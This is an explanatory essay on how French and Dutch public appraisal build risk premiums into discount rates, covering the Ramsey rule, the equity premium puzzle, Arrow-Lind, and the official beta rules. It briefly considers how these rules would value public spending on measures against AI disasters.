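# Risk-adjusted discount rates in French and Dutch public appraisal, and what they imply for AI safety measures

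## How a discount rate can include a price for risk

In public appraisal, analysts compare a project's costs with its benefits to society before a government funds it. Because the costs usually come early and the benefits late, they need a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce a future benefit or cost to state its value today. France and the Netherlands both use a rate with two parts. One part compensates for waiting, and the other, the risk premium, depends on how strongly a project's benefits rise and fall with the whole economy. A project that does well when the economy is strong therefore faces a higher rate than one that does well in a slump.

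How a discount rate accounts for risk matters for public spending on AI safety, meaning measures against disasters that AI systems could cause. Prevention measures make a disaster less likely, while relief measures, such as backup systems or stockpiles, deliver benefits once a disaster has happened. One can argue that the French and Dutch method gives such measures a very low rate, that it gives them an ordinary or even high rate, or that no discount rate can value them properly. All three positions start from the same theory of why a discount rate should include risk.

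### Present value

To find the present value of a benefit, an analyst divides it by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting. Suppose a flood barrier will save 1,000 euros of damage in 30 years, and the rate is 3 percent (all rates here are net of inflation). Dividing 1,000 by 1.03 thirty times leaves about 412 euros. Invested at 3 percent a year, 412 euros would grow to 1,000 euros in 30 years, so economists treat the discount rate as a required return. If the barrier costs less than 412 euros, it returns more than 3 percent a year.

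Over long periods, the choice of rate matters more than almost anything else. The Dutch government's advisory group on discount rates, Werkgroep discontovoet (2015), calculated that one euro a century from now is worth 37 cents today at a rate of 1 percent, 5 cents at 3 percent, and about 1 cent at 5 percent.

### Why a euro is worth more in bad times

An extra euro of consumption adds more welfare for people who have less. Economists call this added welfare marginal utility, and risk aversion, or gamma (γ), measures how fast it falls as consumption rises. At a gamma of 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra euro worth four times as much to them.

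Now take a country where the average person consumes 30,000 euros this year. Next year will bring either a boom, with consumption of 36,000, or a slump, with consumption of 24,000, and the two are equally likely. With a gamma of 2, a euro in the boom counts for 0.69 of a euro today and a euro in the slump counts for 1.56. Three projects each pay 100 euros on average:

| Project | Pays in the boom | Pays in the slump | Value today |
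|---|---|---|---|
| Toll road | 120 | 80 | 104 |
| Fixed payment | 100 | 100 | 113 |
| Emergency stockpile | 80 | 120 | 122 |

The stockpile is worth more than the road, although both pay the same on average, because its euros arrive when people are short of money. Even the fixed payment is worth more than 100, because the value it gains in the slump is larger than the value it loses in the boom. This also affects the discount rate.

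The calculation in the table is a state-by-state valuation: it values a benefit separately in each possible future, with the marginal utility of that future, and then weights the results by probability. In theory this is the most general method, as the Werkgroep discontovoet noted in 2015, but it requires knowledge of every possible outcome and of what a euro is worth in each. Practitioners therefore take a shortcut. They work out the expected benefit, a single number, and put the adjustment for risk into the rate:

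discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × risk premium

The risk-free rate applies to benefits that are certain or whose size is unrelated to the state of the economy. Beta is the percentage by which a project's benefits change when total consumption turns out 1 percent higher. The risk premium is the amount added to the risk-free rate for a project with a beta of 1. France and the Netherlands both use this formula, but France sets a premium for each type of project, while the Netherlands, with two exceptions, prescribes one standard rate that assumes a beta of 1.

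### The Ramsey rule

The theory behind the formula goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 asked how much a society should save. A government weighs the welfare of people at different dates and looks for the return at which giving up a little consumption now, for more later, just breaks even. The successor to the 2015 group, Werkgroep discontovoet (2025), set out the modern version, which allows for an uncertain future and a risky project:

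r = δ + γg − ½γ(γ + 1)σ² + βγσ²

Here r is the discount rate, δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, g is the average yearly growth of consumption per person, σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of that growth, and β is the project's beta. In this theory, consumption includes leisure, nature, safety and health.

The rule follows from the state-by-state method if growth follows a bell curve centred on μ with variance σ². A benefit next year has a present value equal to the average, over all growth outcomes, of its size times the marginal utility in that outcome. If marginal utility is proportional to consumption to the power −γ, and the benefit to consumption to the power β, that average has an exact solution, and comparing it with the expected benefit gives a rate of δ + γμ − ½γ²σ² + βγσ². Average growth g exceeds μ by half the variance, because good years add a little more than bad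 years take away. Rewriting the rate in terms of g gives the rule above. The rule depends heavily on the bell curve, which describes rare disasters poorly.

A numerical example in the annex to the 2025 Dutch report sets time preference at 0, gamma at 2, and the standard deviation of growth, σ, at 3.6 percent. Median growth is 1.8 percent, which makes average growth about 1.86 percent.

A positive rate of time preference, δ, means that the government gives less weight to people's welfare only because they live later. Ramsey thought zero was the most defensible value. Economists still disagree. The Dutch group reports a survey of about 180 experts in which the most common answer was 0 but the average was 1.1 percent. In the example, δ is zero, so it adds nothing to the discount rate.

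The growth term, γg, is there because people in the future will probably be richer. A sacrifice now for their benefit takes from the poorer and gives to the richer, so it has to yield more to be worth making. With γ at 2 and g at about 1.86 percent, the term is 3.73 percent, by far the largest part of the rate.

Precaution, by contrast, lowers the risk-free rate. If future growth is uncertain, people might turn out to be poor, and an extra euro would then be worth a great deal to them. A prudent government therefore invests more than it would if growth were guaranteed, and accepts a lower return. This effect raised the fixed payment in the table to more than 100. In the example, it subtracts ½ × 2 × 3 × 0.036², or 0.39 percentage points, which reduces the risk-free rate from 3.73 to 3.34 percent.

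The last term, βγσ², is the premium for the project's own risk. For a project with a beta of 1, it is 2 × 0.036², or 0.26 points, which brings the full rate to 3.60 percent. That is exactly twice the 1.8 percent in the middle of the growth curve, because when gamma is 2 and beta is 1, the precaution term and the premium cancel out, apart from the small correction between μ and g. The rate then does not depend on the amount of economic uncertainty. More uncertainty lowers the rate for an average project if gamma is above 2 and raises it if gamma is below 2.

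### The equity premium puzzle

The 2025 Dutch report lists a French premium of 2 points and recommends 2.8 points for the Netherlands over the first 35 years, roughly ten times the premium of 0.26 points. The gap is wider with Dutch data. Growth per person in the Netherlands had a standard deviation of 2.63 percent between 1922 and 2024, excluding 1940 to 1948, which gives a premium of only 0.14 points with a gamma of 2.

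The difference arises because investors demand far more for bearing risk than the theory can explain. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott pointed this out in 1985, and economists have called it the equity premium puzzle ever since (equity means company shares). A stronger dislike of risk, meaning a higher gamma, could explain the premium, but with growth as steady as in the example, gamma would have to be about 15 for a premium of 2 points and about 23 for a premium of 3 points. At a gamma of 15, halving a person's consumption would make a euro worth more than 30,000 times as much to them. In a meta-analysis of American and British data that the Dutch group cites, gamma averages 1.6, with a range from 1.2 to 2.0.

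A gamma of 15 would also make the risk-free rate far too high. The growth term would rise to 28 percent and the precaution term to almost 16 percent, leaving a risk-free rate of about 12 percent. The Dutch central bank found that the actual 30-year rate had averaged about zero over a recent year. Even at the modest gamma of 2 in the example, the simple theory gives a risk-free rate that is too high, at 3.34 percent, and a risk premium that is too low.

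The 2025 report of the Werkgroep discontovoet sorts the proposed explanations into two groups. Some economists think that ordinary fluctuations in growth understate the risk investors see, because investors may also be pricing in wars, depressions and other collapses that barely affect the standard deviation of growth. If the economy in the example also has a 2 percent chance of permanently losing a tenth of its output, the risk-free rate falls from 3.34 to 2.79 percent.

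Other economists think the simple theory describes preferences wrongly. It uses gamma to measure both people's dislike of risk and their dislike of inequality between richer and poorer years. Newer models use a separate number for each, so they can set risk aversion high, commonly at 10, without making the growth term very large. That helps but does not close the gap by itself, since 10 × 0.036² is still only 1.3 points. Another idea is that people get used to their standard of living, so even a moderate fall hurts badly.

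None of this has produced a figure that a finance ministry could adopt. The Dutch group's range from the Ramsey rule, with an allowance for catastrophes, is 0.1 to 4.0 percent, and the group uses it as a plausibility check. It bases the actual figure mainly on the return that Dutch households require on their wealth. The premium in the Dutch formula is therefore a market price that the theory behind the formula cannot explain.

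The size of the risk premium matters greatly for a project with an unusual beta. With a risk-free rate of zero, a benefit of one euro in 30 years with a beta of 1 has a present value of 93 cents at the theoretical premium of 0.26 points, and 48 cents at a premium of 2.5 points, which is in the middle of the range that governments use. If the theoretical figure were right, it would hardly matter whether a safety measure had a beta of 1 or 0. At market prices, a beta of 0 instead of 1 about doubles the measure's value, so any strong conclusion about a distant benefit that is based on beta depends on the market figure.

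### Whether a state can ignore risk

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments need no risk premium. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* quotes their conclusion that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments". They reasoned that a state can spread the outcome of a project over millions of taxpayers. This holds even for a single project, so the argument does not rely on good and bad luck averaging out across many projects.

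Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose 100 million euros, for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as whether the engineers hit hard rock. With 1 million taxpayers, each gains or loses 100 euros. Somebody who consumes 30,000 euros a year and has a gamma of 2 would pay about 33 cents to avoid that gamble, so the risk costs the country about 333,000 euros. With 10 million taxpayers, each gains or loses 10 euros. The cost per person falls to a third of a cent, a hundredth of what it was, and the total falls to about 33,000 euros. As the population grows, the total cost of the risk shrinks towards zero, so the state can consider only the expected benefit.

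But suppose the gain comes in years when everyone's consumption is 3.6 percent above normal, and the loss in years when it is 3.6 percent below. Each of the 10 million taxpayers then loses 10 euros in a year when they are already 1,080 euros short. The risk costs each of them 72 cents, or 7.2 million euros in total. With 1 million taxpayers, it costs 7.20 euros each, and the total is the same. Spreading the loss among more people doesn't reduce the total cost, because everyone's consumption is low at the same time and nobody can insure the others.

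Arrow and Lind knew this, and their theorem requires a project's returns to be independent of people's incomes. It also requires that the government collect all benefits, pay all costs and pass on the balance through taxes, and that each person's share become negligible as the population grows. In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees concluded that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. Independence is unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns follow national income closely. Each person's share does not become negligible for a public good, which each person enjoys in full however many others do, or for a project that benefits a small group.

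They found a subtler problem in the tax system. Even when a project's return has no link to anyone's gross income, taxing the return or using it to fund public spending can link it to people's after-tax income. This link may be negative, in which case an analyst who ignores it undervalues the project.

Later critics have been harsher. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* accepts the result for benefits that are independent of the economy and spread over a large population. It argues that governments were wrong to apply the result to everything else, and that doing so helped the public sector expand in several Western countries. The historical claim is much harder to establish than the theoretical one. The economist Deborah Lucas has called the original proposition radical and argued that governments should use market rates for risky investments.

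Both countries' formula keeps one part of the theorem. It includes a premium for risks that a project shares with the whole economy, but not for risks peculiar to the project, such as bad management or hard rock. The 2015 Werkgroep discontovoet added the case of a dike breach that costs lives, which does not fit neatly into either category. The breach is local, but the victims cannot spread the loss, and the group thought that this kind of risk needs a different valuation.

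### What a beta of 1, 0 or less than 0 means

If traffic on a toll road grows and shrinks in step with the economy, its toll revenue has a beta of 1, meaning that revenue turns out 1 percent higher than expected when consumption does. With a risk-free rate of zero and a premium of 2.5 points, the analyst discounts the revenue at 2.5 percent, and 100 euros expected in 30 years are worth 48 euros today. The road's net benefit is more sensitive to the economy because upkeep is fixed. If the road earns 100 euros and upkeep is 60 euros, a 1 percent rise in revenue raises the net benefit from 40 to 41 euros. That is a 2.5 percent rise, so the net benefit has a beta of 2.5. The 2015 Dutch group compared this effect of fixed upkeep to buying shares with borrowed money.

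A fixed payment, such as a rent set by contract for 30 years, has a beta of 0, so the analyst discounts it at the risk-free rate. If that rate is zero, 100 euros of future rent are worth 100 euros today. An uncertain payment can also have a beta of 0. The winnings from a state lottery ticket are uncertain, but they don't depend on the economy, so the analyst discounts the expected prize at the same rate as the rent.

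A relief measure can have a beta below 0. For example, a stockpile of food and generators is nearly useless in a prosperous year and saves a great deal in a collapse. At a beta of −1, the formula subtracts the premium from the risk-free rate, which gives a discount rate of −2.5 percent. Discounting at a negative rate makes a future benefit larger, so 100 euros of expected help in 30 years have a present value of about 214 euros, more than four times that of the same expected sum from the toll road.

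## France: a premium for each type of project

Since the end of 2012, French law has required the sponsors of civil investment projects to appraise what a project will bring to society before the state pays for it. The requirement applies from 20 million euros of state funding, and above 100 million, independent experts check the appraisal (Gostner and Ni, 2023). Their *Guide de l'évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics* is the current official manual, and its discount rates derive from three expert reports published in 2005, 2011 and 2013.

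### From 8 percent to 4 percent

In 1985 the state planning agency, the Commissariat général du Plan, set the public discount rate at 8 percent. This was the 6 percent it expected an extra investment in industry to earn, plus 2 points. Gostner and Ni describe the 2 points as a margin to keep public projects from displacing private ones with a better return, while an official economic note, *Taux d'actualisation public et calcul économique* (2005), treats them as a premium for uncertainty about growth and the international situation. The same 2 points applied to every project, regardless of how closely it was tied to the economy.

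At a discount rate of 8 percent, 100 euros in 30 years are worth 10 euros today. A government audit of large transport projects in 2003 objected that this rate led to the rejection of many long-lived investments. *Révision du taux d'actualisation des investissements publics* (Lebègue 2005), an expert group's report, proposed lowering the rate to 4 percent for the first 30 years, falling towards 2 percent over very long horizons. At 4 percent, the same 100 euros are worth 31 euros today.

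The group justified the lower rate with the Ramsey rule and meant it as a risk-free rate. Analysts were to account for risk separately in each project's calculation, but the group did not look closely at how they should do this.

### Why one rate for all favours the wrong projects

A second commission, led by the economist Christian Gollier, took up the question. In *Le calcul du risque dans les investissements publics*, Gollier (2011) explained that the authorities had long demanded a high return as general protection against risk and against promoters who exaggerate benefits and understate costs. He objected that a flat margin applies equally to projects with very different risks.

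Using a single discount rate for all projects can lead a ministry to choose the wrong ones. In 2013, France adopted a risk-free rate of 2.5 percent and a risk premium of 2 points. With these values, a long-distance railway with a beta of 1.7 should return 2.5 + 1.7 × 2, or 5.9 percent, while an emergency water reserve with a beta of 0 needs to return only 2.5 percent. If the railway is expected to earn 5 percent and the reserve 3.5 percent, a ministry that applies 4.5 percent to both would wrongly build the railway and reject the reserve.

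A state that uses a flat rate for decades accumulates projects whose benefits shrink in a recession and rejects projects whose benefits would have held up. The error is also larger for more distant benefits. For benefits 30 years away, the flat rate overvalues the railway by about half and undervalues the reserve by more than 40 percent.

Sponsors cannot bargain over a flat rate, which is its one practical merit. Once the rate depends on beta, every ministry has a reason to argue for a low beta. Gollier's commission accepted that difficulty and recommended a premium that varies with beta, so that a project which insures the country receives a bonus. Geerolf, in *Le bêta dans l'évaluation socio-économique publique*, quotes a passage of the report in which the commission suggests a premium of about 3 points. The commission based that figure on a gamma of 2 and a model that included catastrophes,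 but thought investors' behaviour would justify a much higher figure.

### The 2013 rule

The commission under the transport economist Émile Quinet turned the principle into numbers. Quinet (2013), in *Cost benefit assessment of public investments*, argued that projects whose benefits rise with growth amplify the economy's fluctuations, whereas others stabilise it and deserve preference. Gostner and Ni give the resulting rule:

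- until 2070, discount rate = 2.5 percent + beta × 2 percent
- after 2070, discount rate = 1.5 percent + beta × 3 percent

Beta here relates a project's net benefits to GDP per head, whereas the theory uses consumption. At a beta of 1, the rate is 4.5 percent before and after the 2070 switch, so an average project is unaffected. The rate changes for all other projects. It falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent at a beta of 0 and rises from 5.9 to 6.6 percent at a beta of 1.7. These changes reflect uncertainty about economic growth so far ahead, which strengthens the motive for precaution, lowering the risk-free rate, and also raises the risk premium.

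For large projects, the commission also wanted analysts to test benefits under standard economic scenarios. For transport, it published betas of 1.1 for urban passengers, 1.2 for regional passengers, 1.4 for rail freight and 1.7 for long-distance passengers.

Because the system was new to its users, the commission recommended that they also run the calculation at a single rate of 4.5 percent for a transitional period. Baumstark, Betry and Crémel (2020) reported in *Les modalités d'usage de la valeur de l'action pour le climat* that sponsors were still usually relying on that rate seven years later.

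### How solid is the beta for health?

Outside transport, the only French figures of this period came from the fourth annex of the Gollier report. The annex, presented in its title as "quelques pistes" (some leads) for determining a project's beta, includes beta estimates by Pierre Fery, the commission's rapporteur, of 0.11 for education and −0.24 for health.

If these numbers are taken at face value, health benefits would have a discount rate of 2.02 percent under the 2013 rule, and 100 euros of them in 30 years would be worth 55 euros today, compared with 27 euros at 4.5 percent. Education benefits would have a rate of 2.72 percent, and 100 euros of them in 30 years would be worth 45 euros today.

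Economists usually estimate a sector's beta by fitting a straight line to past data on the sector's yearly growth and GDP growth, and taking the slope. The slope is hard to estimate precisely when GDP growth varies little. The variance of French growth per head between 1973 and 2016 was 0.023 percent, which means a standard deviation of about 1.5 percent. If a health series typically deviates from the fitted line by 2 percentage points a year, the standard error of the slope over those four decades is about 0.2. An estimate of −0.24 would then be compatible with any true beta from roughly −0.6 to 0.2, so nobody could be confident that the true beta was below zero, or that health and education had different betas.

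A larger problem is that the rule depends on how a project's benefits respond to GDP, while sector statistics mostly record activity or spending. Public insurance keeps paying for hospital treatment in a recession, so health activity can appear to be unrelated to GDP or even to move against it. That tells us little about what a treatment is worth to the country. *L'usage des bêtas socio-économiques dans l'évaluation socio-économique des projets d'investissements publics* (Commissariat général à l'investissement, 2017) called for proper studies in two steps, estimating first how a sector's activity responds to GDP, then how the main benefits respond, with price and volume kept apart.

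The second step could remove most of the bonus for health. If the number of treatments has a beta of −0.24 but the value society puts on each one rises in proportion to income, the two effects add up to a beta of 0.76, and the rate under the 2013 rule is 4.02 percent.

The Commissariat, the prime minister's office for public investment, called Fery's work a preliminary study and asked whether somebody should update it. I would put little weight on the figure of −0.24, except as a sign that health spending does not follow GDP closely.

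### What analysts did with the betas

The Commissariat was well placed to judge, because it organised the independent reviews of the largest projects. By the end of 2016 it had received 44 of them:

| Sector | Projects | Sponsor calculated a net value to society | Reviewers calculated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Higher education and research | 10 | 0 | 1 |
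| Other | 6 | 1 | 1 |

No one had put a value on the benefits of hospital projects, so the question of which beta to use never arose. Analysts outside transport who attempted a full calculation mostly used the uniform 4.5 percent, including for rural broadband, the MicroCarb satellite project and the national weather service's supercomputer. The reviewers of a heating network chose a beta of 0.5 and asked for better evidence.

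Transport analysts did use betas, except on road projects. They applied the official betas to passengers and freight, a beta of 1 to carbon emissions and a beta of 0.5 to investment costs. A beta of 1 leaves the rate for carbon at 4.5 percent. A beta of 0.5 gives a rate of 3.5 percent for investment costs, which lowered the total cost slightly, by about 1 percent for the Charles de Gaulle Express, a rail link to the Paris airport. A lower rate reduces the total cost only if analysts state all values at a date after most of the spending, because they then carry the earlier costs forward with interest.

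The betas above 1 did the real work. Setting each project's net value at 4.5 percent to 100, the Commissariat found:

| Project | At 4 percent | With betas |
|---|---|---|
| Paris metro line 14 South | 118 | 84 |
| Paris metro line 15 West | 126 | 80 |
| Serqueux–Gisors railway | not given | 68 |
| Charles de Gaulle Express | 129 | 62 |
| Paris metro line 15 East | 134 | 55 |
| Paris metro line 17 North | 137 | 51 |
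| South-western high-speed line | not given | 43 or 59 |
| Paris metro line 18 | 146 | 13 |

The south-western line probably has two values because its analysts tried betas of 1.45 and 1.7 for its passengers. A net value is a small difference between two large sums, so line 18's could collapse even though its beta of 1.1 raises the rate by only 0.2 points until 2070. If a line has benefits worth 1,100 and costs of 1,000, its net value is 100, and cutting the benefits by 8 percent leaves 12. The table therefore shows how thin a project's margin was at least as much as how risky the project was.

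Sponsors did not draw attention to the results with betas, because these were less favorable than the results at 4.5 percent. The Commissariat attributed this reluctance to the official list, which gave betas only for transport, where they exceed 1. In its view, this gave official figures and arguments only to those who lost from the change. A hospital or university might have gained from a low beta but had no official value to cite.

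The Commissariat asked a new expert committee to consider three options: updating Fery's study, commissioning a separate study for each sector, or calculating a beta for each project whose forecasts already covered several paths for GDP. The third would take little work. For example, if a project's benefits are 3 percent higher in a scenario where GDP per head is 2 percent higher, its beta is 1.5.

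### The 2021 revision

The committee, under the economist Roger Guesnerie, reviewed the whole system and gave its opinion in June 2021. Real interest rates had fallen and the outlook for French growth had weakened, which argued for a lower risk-free rate. The committee wanted to keep the premium high, because climate change or a new epidemic could bring shocks like Covid. Gostner and Ni set out the new rule, which covers 2021 to 2070:

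discount rate = 1.2 percent + beta × 2 percent

At a beta of 1 the rate is 3.2 percent, and analysts who do not know the beta must use 1.

A second formula came with the first, and it is easy to overlook. Analysts usually estimate a benefit as it would be in today's economy. If the benefit has a beta of 1, it will grow with the economy, so they have to enlarge it before they discount it. The expected benefit grows each year by

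beta × 1.15 percent + ½ × beta² × 0.9 percent

The 1.15 percent is forecast growth per head, and the squared term is included because uncertainty about growth raises the average benefit. At a beta of 1, benefits grow by 1.6 percent a year, so the net rate is 3.2 − 1.6 = 1.6 percent. At a beta of 0, benefits do not grow, and the net rate is 1.2 percent. The gap between the two rates is therefore 0.4 points, compared with 2 points before subtracting growth in benefits.

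Like the Dutch group, the committee ran into the equity premium puzzle. With a gamma of 2, a premium of 2 points would require growth to have a variance of 1 percent, but in France it has been 0.374 percent since 1820. The committee therefore added rare disasters, following the economist Robert Barro. In its model, ordinary growth follows a bell curve, and each year also has a 3.83 percent chance of a disaster, or one in 26 years. A disaster reduces GDP per head by at least 10 percent, and by about 21 percent on average.

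With the committee's values, the guide's formulas give a risk-free rate of 1.32 percent. Time preference adds 0.44 points and growth in ordinary years adds 5.19. Precaution against ordinary fluctuations subtracts 0.53 points. Precaution against disasters subtracts 3.78 points and is the main reason the French risk-free rate is low.

Some of these inputs are more choices than measurements. The committee voted on time preference. It took the variance of growth from 1913 to 2016, a period that includes two world wars and has the highest variance of any it considered. It also raised gamma from 2 to 2.478, which Gostner and Ni state was necessary to keep the premium at 2 points. With a gamma of 2 and everything else unchanged, the model's rate for a beta of 1 would exceed its rate for a beta of 0 by about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 at the higher gamma. The model can produce a premium of this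 size under defensible assumptions, but it is not independent evidence for 2 points.

The official formula is also a straight line drawn through a curve:

| Beta | 2013 rule, until 2070 | 2021 rule | 2021 model, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | −0.8% | −1.13% |
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.32% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 2.90% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.05% |

The exact discount rate falls by 2.45 points as beta goes from 0 to −1, but rises by only 1.15 points as beta goes from 1 to 2. Disasters explain the difference, because a benefit that grows in a collapse arrives when money is extremely scarce. The simplified rule therefore assigns a lower value than the underlying model to measures whose benefits come in disasters.

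### After 2070, and since 2021

The 2021 opinion left the period after 2070 open. According to France Stratégie's *Réunion plénière du 15 mai 2023* (2023), the minutes of a meeting, committee member Joël Maurice proposed a rate of 0.6 percent + beta × 2.5 percent for the years 2071 to 2170. His colleagues raised two doubts. First, using the higher premium means assuming that a project's beta stays the same for a century, although economists struggle to estimate beta even today and the structure of the economy will change. Second, the rate would be negative for betas below −0.24, compared with −0.6 before 2070, which would give the distant future priority over the present.

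That threshold happens to equal Fery's estimate for health, so his estimate would give health benefits after 2070 a discount rate of zero. The committee adopted nothing at the meeting and agreed to consult its members in writing.

France Stratégie (2022) also recorded a proposal to value projects in a handful of economic scenarios instead of using betas. In a separate article, Gollier recommends a premium that rises from 1 percentage point in the short term to 3 points in the long term, with a risk-free rate that falls to 1 percent beyond 100 years.

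The 2021 rule was still official in 2025. France Stratégie (2025) reported a new official value for an avoided tonne of carbon dioxide that rises by 3.2 percent a year until 2060, in line with the discount rate. At a beta of 1, this rise offsets the discounting, so a tonne avoided in 2050 has the same present value as one avoided in 2030.

A 2018 guide gave flood protection a beta of 0, and therefore a discount rate of 2.5 percent until 2070 and 1.5 percent afterwards. In *Taux d'actualisation pour les projets de prévention d'inondation*, Maurice, Ni and colleagues (2025) raised the beta to 1. They reasoned that a beta of 0 is implausible because flood damage depends on the state of the economy in the year of the flood. They had no measured value, so they used the default and called for a study of French flood damage over time.

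The recommended rate is 1.6 percent, net of growth in benefits, with tests between 1.2 and 3.2 percent. In one example, a dyke costs 400,000 euros over five years and then prevents 52,000 euros of damage a year until year 50. Its net value is 1.19 million euros, compared with about 0.9 million at a constant 2.5 percent, which is roughly the old rule. The dyke gained value even though its beta went up, because the risk-free rate had fallen and analysts now had to count the growth in avoided damage. An analyst who discounted at 3.2 percent but forgot that growth would seriously undervalue the dyke, at only about 0.72 million.

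Maurice and colleagues also confirmed that the rates after 2070 were still under review in September 2025. Two months later, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan (2025), the planning body now responsible for appraisal methods, announced that its scientific council had started a series of studies to strengthen those methods. No replacement for the 2021 rule seems to have appeared by late 2026.

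### What a project with a negative beta can claim

The guide does not rule out a negative beta or a negative rate. Its formula has no floor, and its table includes betas as low as −1. Gostner and Ni criticise the old uniform 4.5 percent rate for ignoring that health investment is long-term and moves against the economic cycle. Gollier (2022), in *Taux d'actualisation intergénérationnel*, lists hospitals, strategic stocks and prevention as cases where the insurance effect matters.

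However, a sponsor who wants to use a negative beta faces the committee's default, which assigns a beta of 1 to every sector without an official value. The committee has set provisional betas for transport and civil engineering, but health has none, so the guide's criticism applies to its own default too, though at 3.2 percent instead of the earlier 4.5. The default also favors any such sector whose true beta is above 1. In 2023, the working group on sector betas was still planning its statistical work on transport, with energy and climate as possible next steps.

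The choice between the formula and the default matters a lot for a relief measure. For example, suppose a stockpile has a beta of −1 and is expected to provide 100 euros of help in 30 years. Under the formula, its discount rate is −0.8 percent and the help is worth 127 euros today. Under the default, the help is worth 39 euros.

With the second formula, the stockpile's present value is about one and two thirds times that of a project with the default beta, down from more than three times. Suppose the help from each would be worth 100 euros in today's economy. At the stockpile's beta of −1, the expected help shrinks to 81 euros over 30 years, because the country will probably be richer and need the stockpile less, and its present value is 103 euros. At the default beta of 1, the expected help grows to 161 euros, and its present value is 63 euros.

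Measures against AI disasters have no official beta either. A French analyst who followed the guide today would discount their expected benefits at 3.2 percent and assume that those benefits grow by 1.6 percent a year.

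## The Netherlands: one standard rate and two exceptions

Dutch officials accept the theory behind the French rule. In 2015 the Werkgroep discontovoet wrote that every project, and in principle every stream of costs or benefits within it, has its own beta, which analysts would ideally use. But the group advised against asking analysts to do this, because the betas of individual projects are hard to establish. It chose a standard rate that assumes a beta of 1, and accepted a different rate only where the risk clearly differs and research supports the change.

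### The case for a standard rate

Dutch analysts produce more than 100 social cost-benefit analyses a year. Some told the 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet that they usually lack the time and money to research even the price corrections they need, and a beta is at least as hard to estimate. Before 2015, some analysts picked rates ad hoc. They might discount demolition costs without a risk premium, for example, because those costs seemed less risky than the benefits. The 2025 group found that analysts apply even the two current exceptions to the standard rate differently and sometimes argue with their clients about them, and giving every project its own beta would lead to many more such arguments.

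The standard rate also has an economic justification, since money that the state does not invest can earn a return elsewhere in the economy and a public project should earn at least as much. The Dutch groups estimate that return from the wealth of all Dutch households, including their homes and pensions. This return is the right benchmark for a project of average risk.

Practitioners also told the 2025 group that uncertainty about the discount rate is often minor compared with the other risks in an analysis. That is plausible for projects close to the average. At the rates now in force, 100 euros in 30 years is worth 44 euros today at a beta of 1, 51 euros at 0.8 and 37 euros at 1.2. But at a beta of 0 it is worth the full 100 euros.

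### 2015: a rate for each policy field

Until 2015 the standard rate was 5.5 percent, made up of a risk-free rate of 2.5 percent and a premium of 3 points. Interest rates had fallen, and the Werkgroep discontovoet lowered the risk-free rate to zero but kept the premium, which gave a standard rate of 3 percent for all periods. This raised the present value of 100 euros in 30 years from 20 to 41 euros.

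The government had also asked whether different policy fields should have different rates. The group made a few distinctions:

| Field | Rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most projects, including health | 3% | Standard |
| Infrastructure with high fixed costs | 4.5% | Fixed costs make the net benefit more sensitive to the economy |
| Nature | 3%, with values rising 1% a year | Nature becomes scarcer |
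| Education | 5% | Equals the measured return on an extra year of education |
| Physical projects, if the analysis covers only fixed costs | 1% | These costs vary little with the economy |

Only the rates for infrastructure and fixed costs reflect a view about beta. With a risk-free rate of zero and a premium of 3 points, they imply betas of 1.5 and one third. The group set the education rate equal to the return on education because nobody fully understood why that return was so high. An average education measure therefore just breaks even.

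The cabinet adopted all the advice (Werkgroep discontovoet, 2020) and changed the education rate to 3.75 percent in 2018. Analysts could use another rate only if convincing scientific research supported it. The CPB, the government's economic research bureau, and the PBL, its environmental counterpart, jointly judged whether the research was good enough.

The infrastructure rate applied to costs as well as benefits. At 4.5 percent, 100 euros of road maintenance in 30 years count as 27 euros today, compared with 41 euros at 3 percent. The group had raised the rate because fixed costs make a road riskier, but the higher rate had the awkward side effect of making future fixed costs count for less.

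### 2020: two exceptions

The 2020 Werkgroep discontovoet dropped the separate rates for policy fields and instead made exceptions for particular costs and benefits within a project. It lowered the standard rate to 2.25 percent, the sum of a risk-free rate of −1 percent and a risk premium of 3.25 percentage points. The risk-free rate was negative because safe long-term investments had recently lost about 1 percent a year after inflation.

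The first exception covers the fixed costs of investments with virtually no other use. The owner of a lock or a railway tunnel has to maintain it however few people use it, and cannot sell it to recover the money. Such costs fall less than consumption does in a slump, so the group gave them a beta of 0.8, which yields a rate of −1 + 0.8 × 3.25, or 1.6 percent.

The second exception is for benefits that rise much faster than use, if use depends on the state of the economy. The main example is the travel time saved by removing a bottleneck. In a weak economy traffic flows freely anyway, so an extra lane saves almost no time. Once traffic exceeds the capacity of the old road, the savings grow steeply. The group gave these benefits a beta of 1.2, and therefore a rate of 2.9 percent.

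Both betas were expert judgements. The 2020 group asked for research into other costs and benefits with a clearly different risk profile, to be done before its successor started work. The 2025 group reports only a narrower effort, in which the transport ministry's research institute explored how to estimate the beta of unavoidable costs and found no concrete leads. The 2025 group therefore kept the beta of 0.8, and said that none of the experts it consulted had suggested the figure was wrong. In 2015, the 1 percent rate for a stream of fixed costs had implied a beta of one third.

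### The rates since January 2026

The 2025 Werkgroep discontovoet kept both exceptions, raised the beta for congestion benefits and made every rate fall after 35 years:

| Rate | Applies to | Beta | Years 0–35 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everything else | 1 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Low | Unavoidable costs | 0.8 | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| High | Strongly cyclical benefits | 1.5 | 4.2% | 2.7% |

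The risk-free rate is now zero for all periods, so each discount rate consists entirely of a risk premium. The standard premium is 2.8 percentage points for the first 35 years and 1.8 after that, and the low and high rates are 0.8 and 1.5 times those figures, rounded. The CPB had calculated that Dutch households require a return of 2.8 percent on their net wealth, with a range of 1.8 to 3.8 percent under other assumptions. The standard rate rose from 2.25 to 2.8 percent because the risk-free rate rose by one percentage point while the premium fell by only 0.45.

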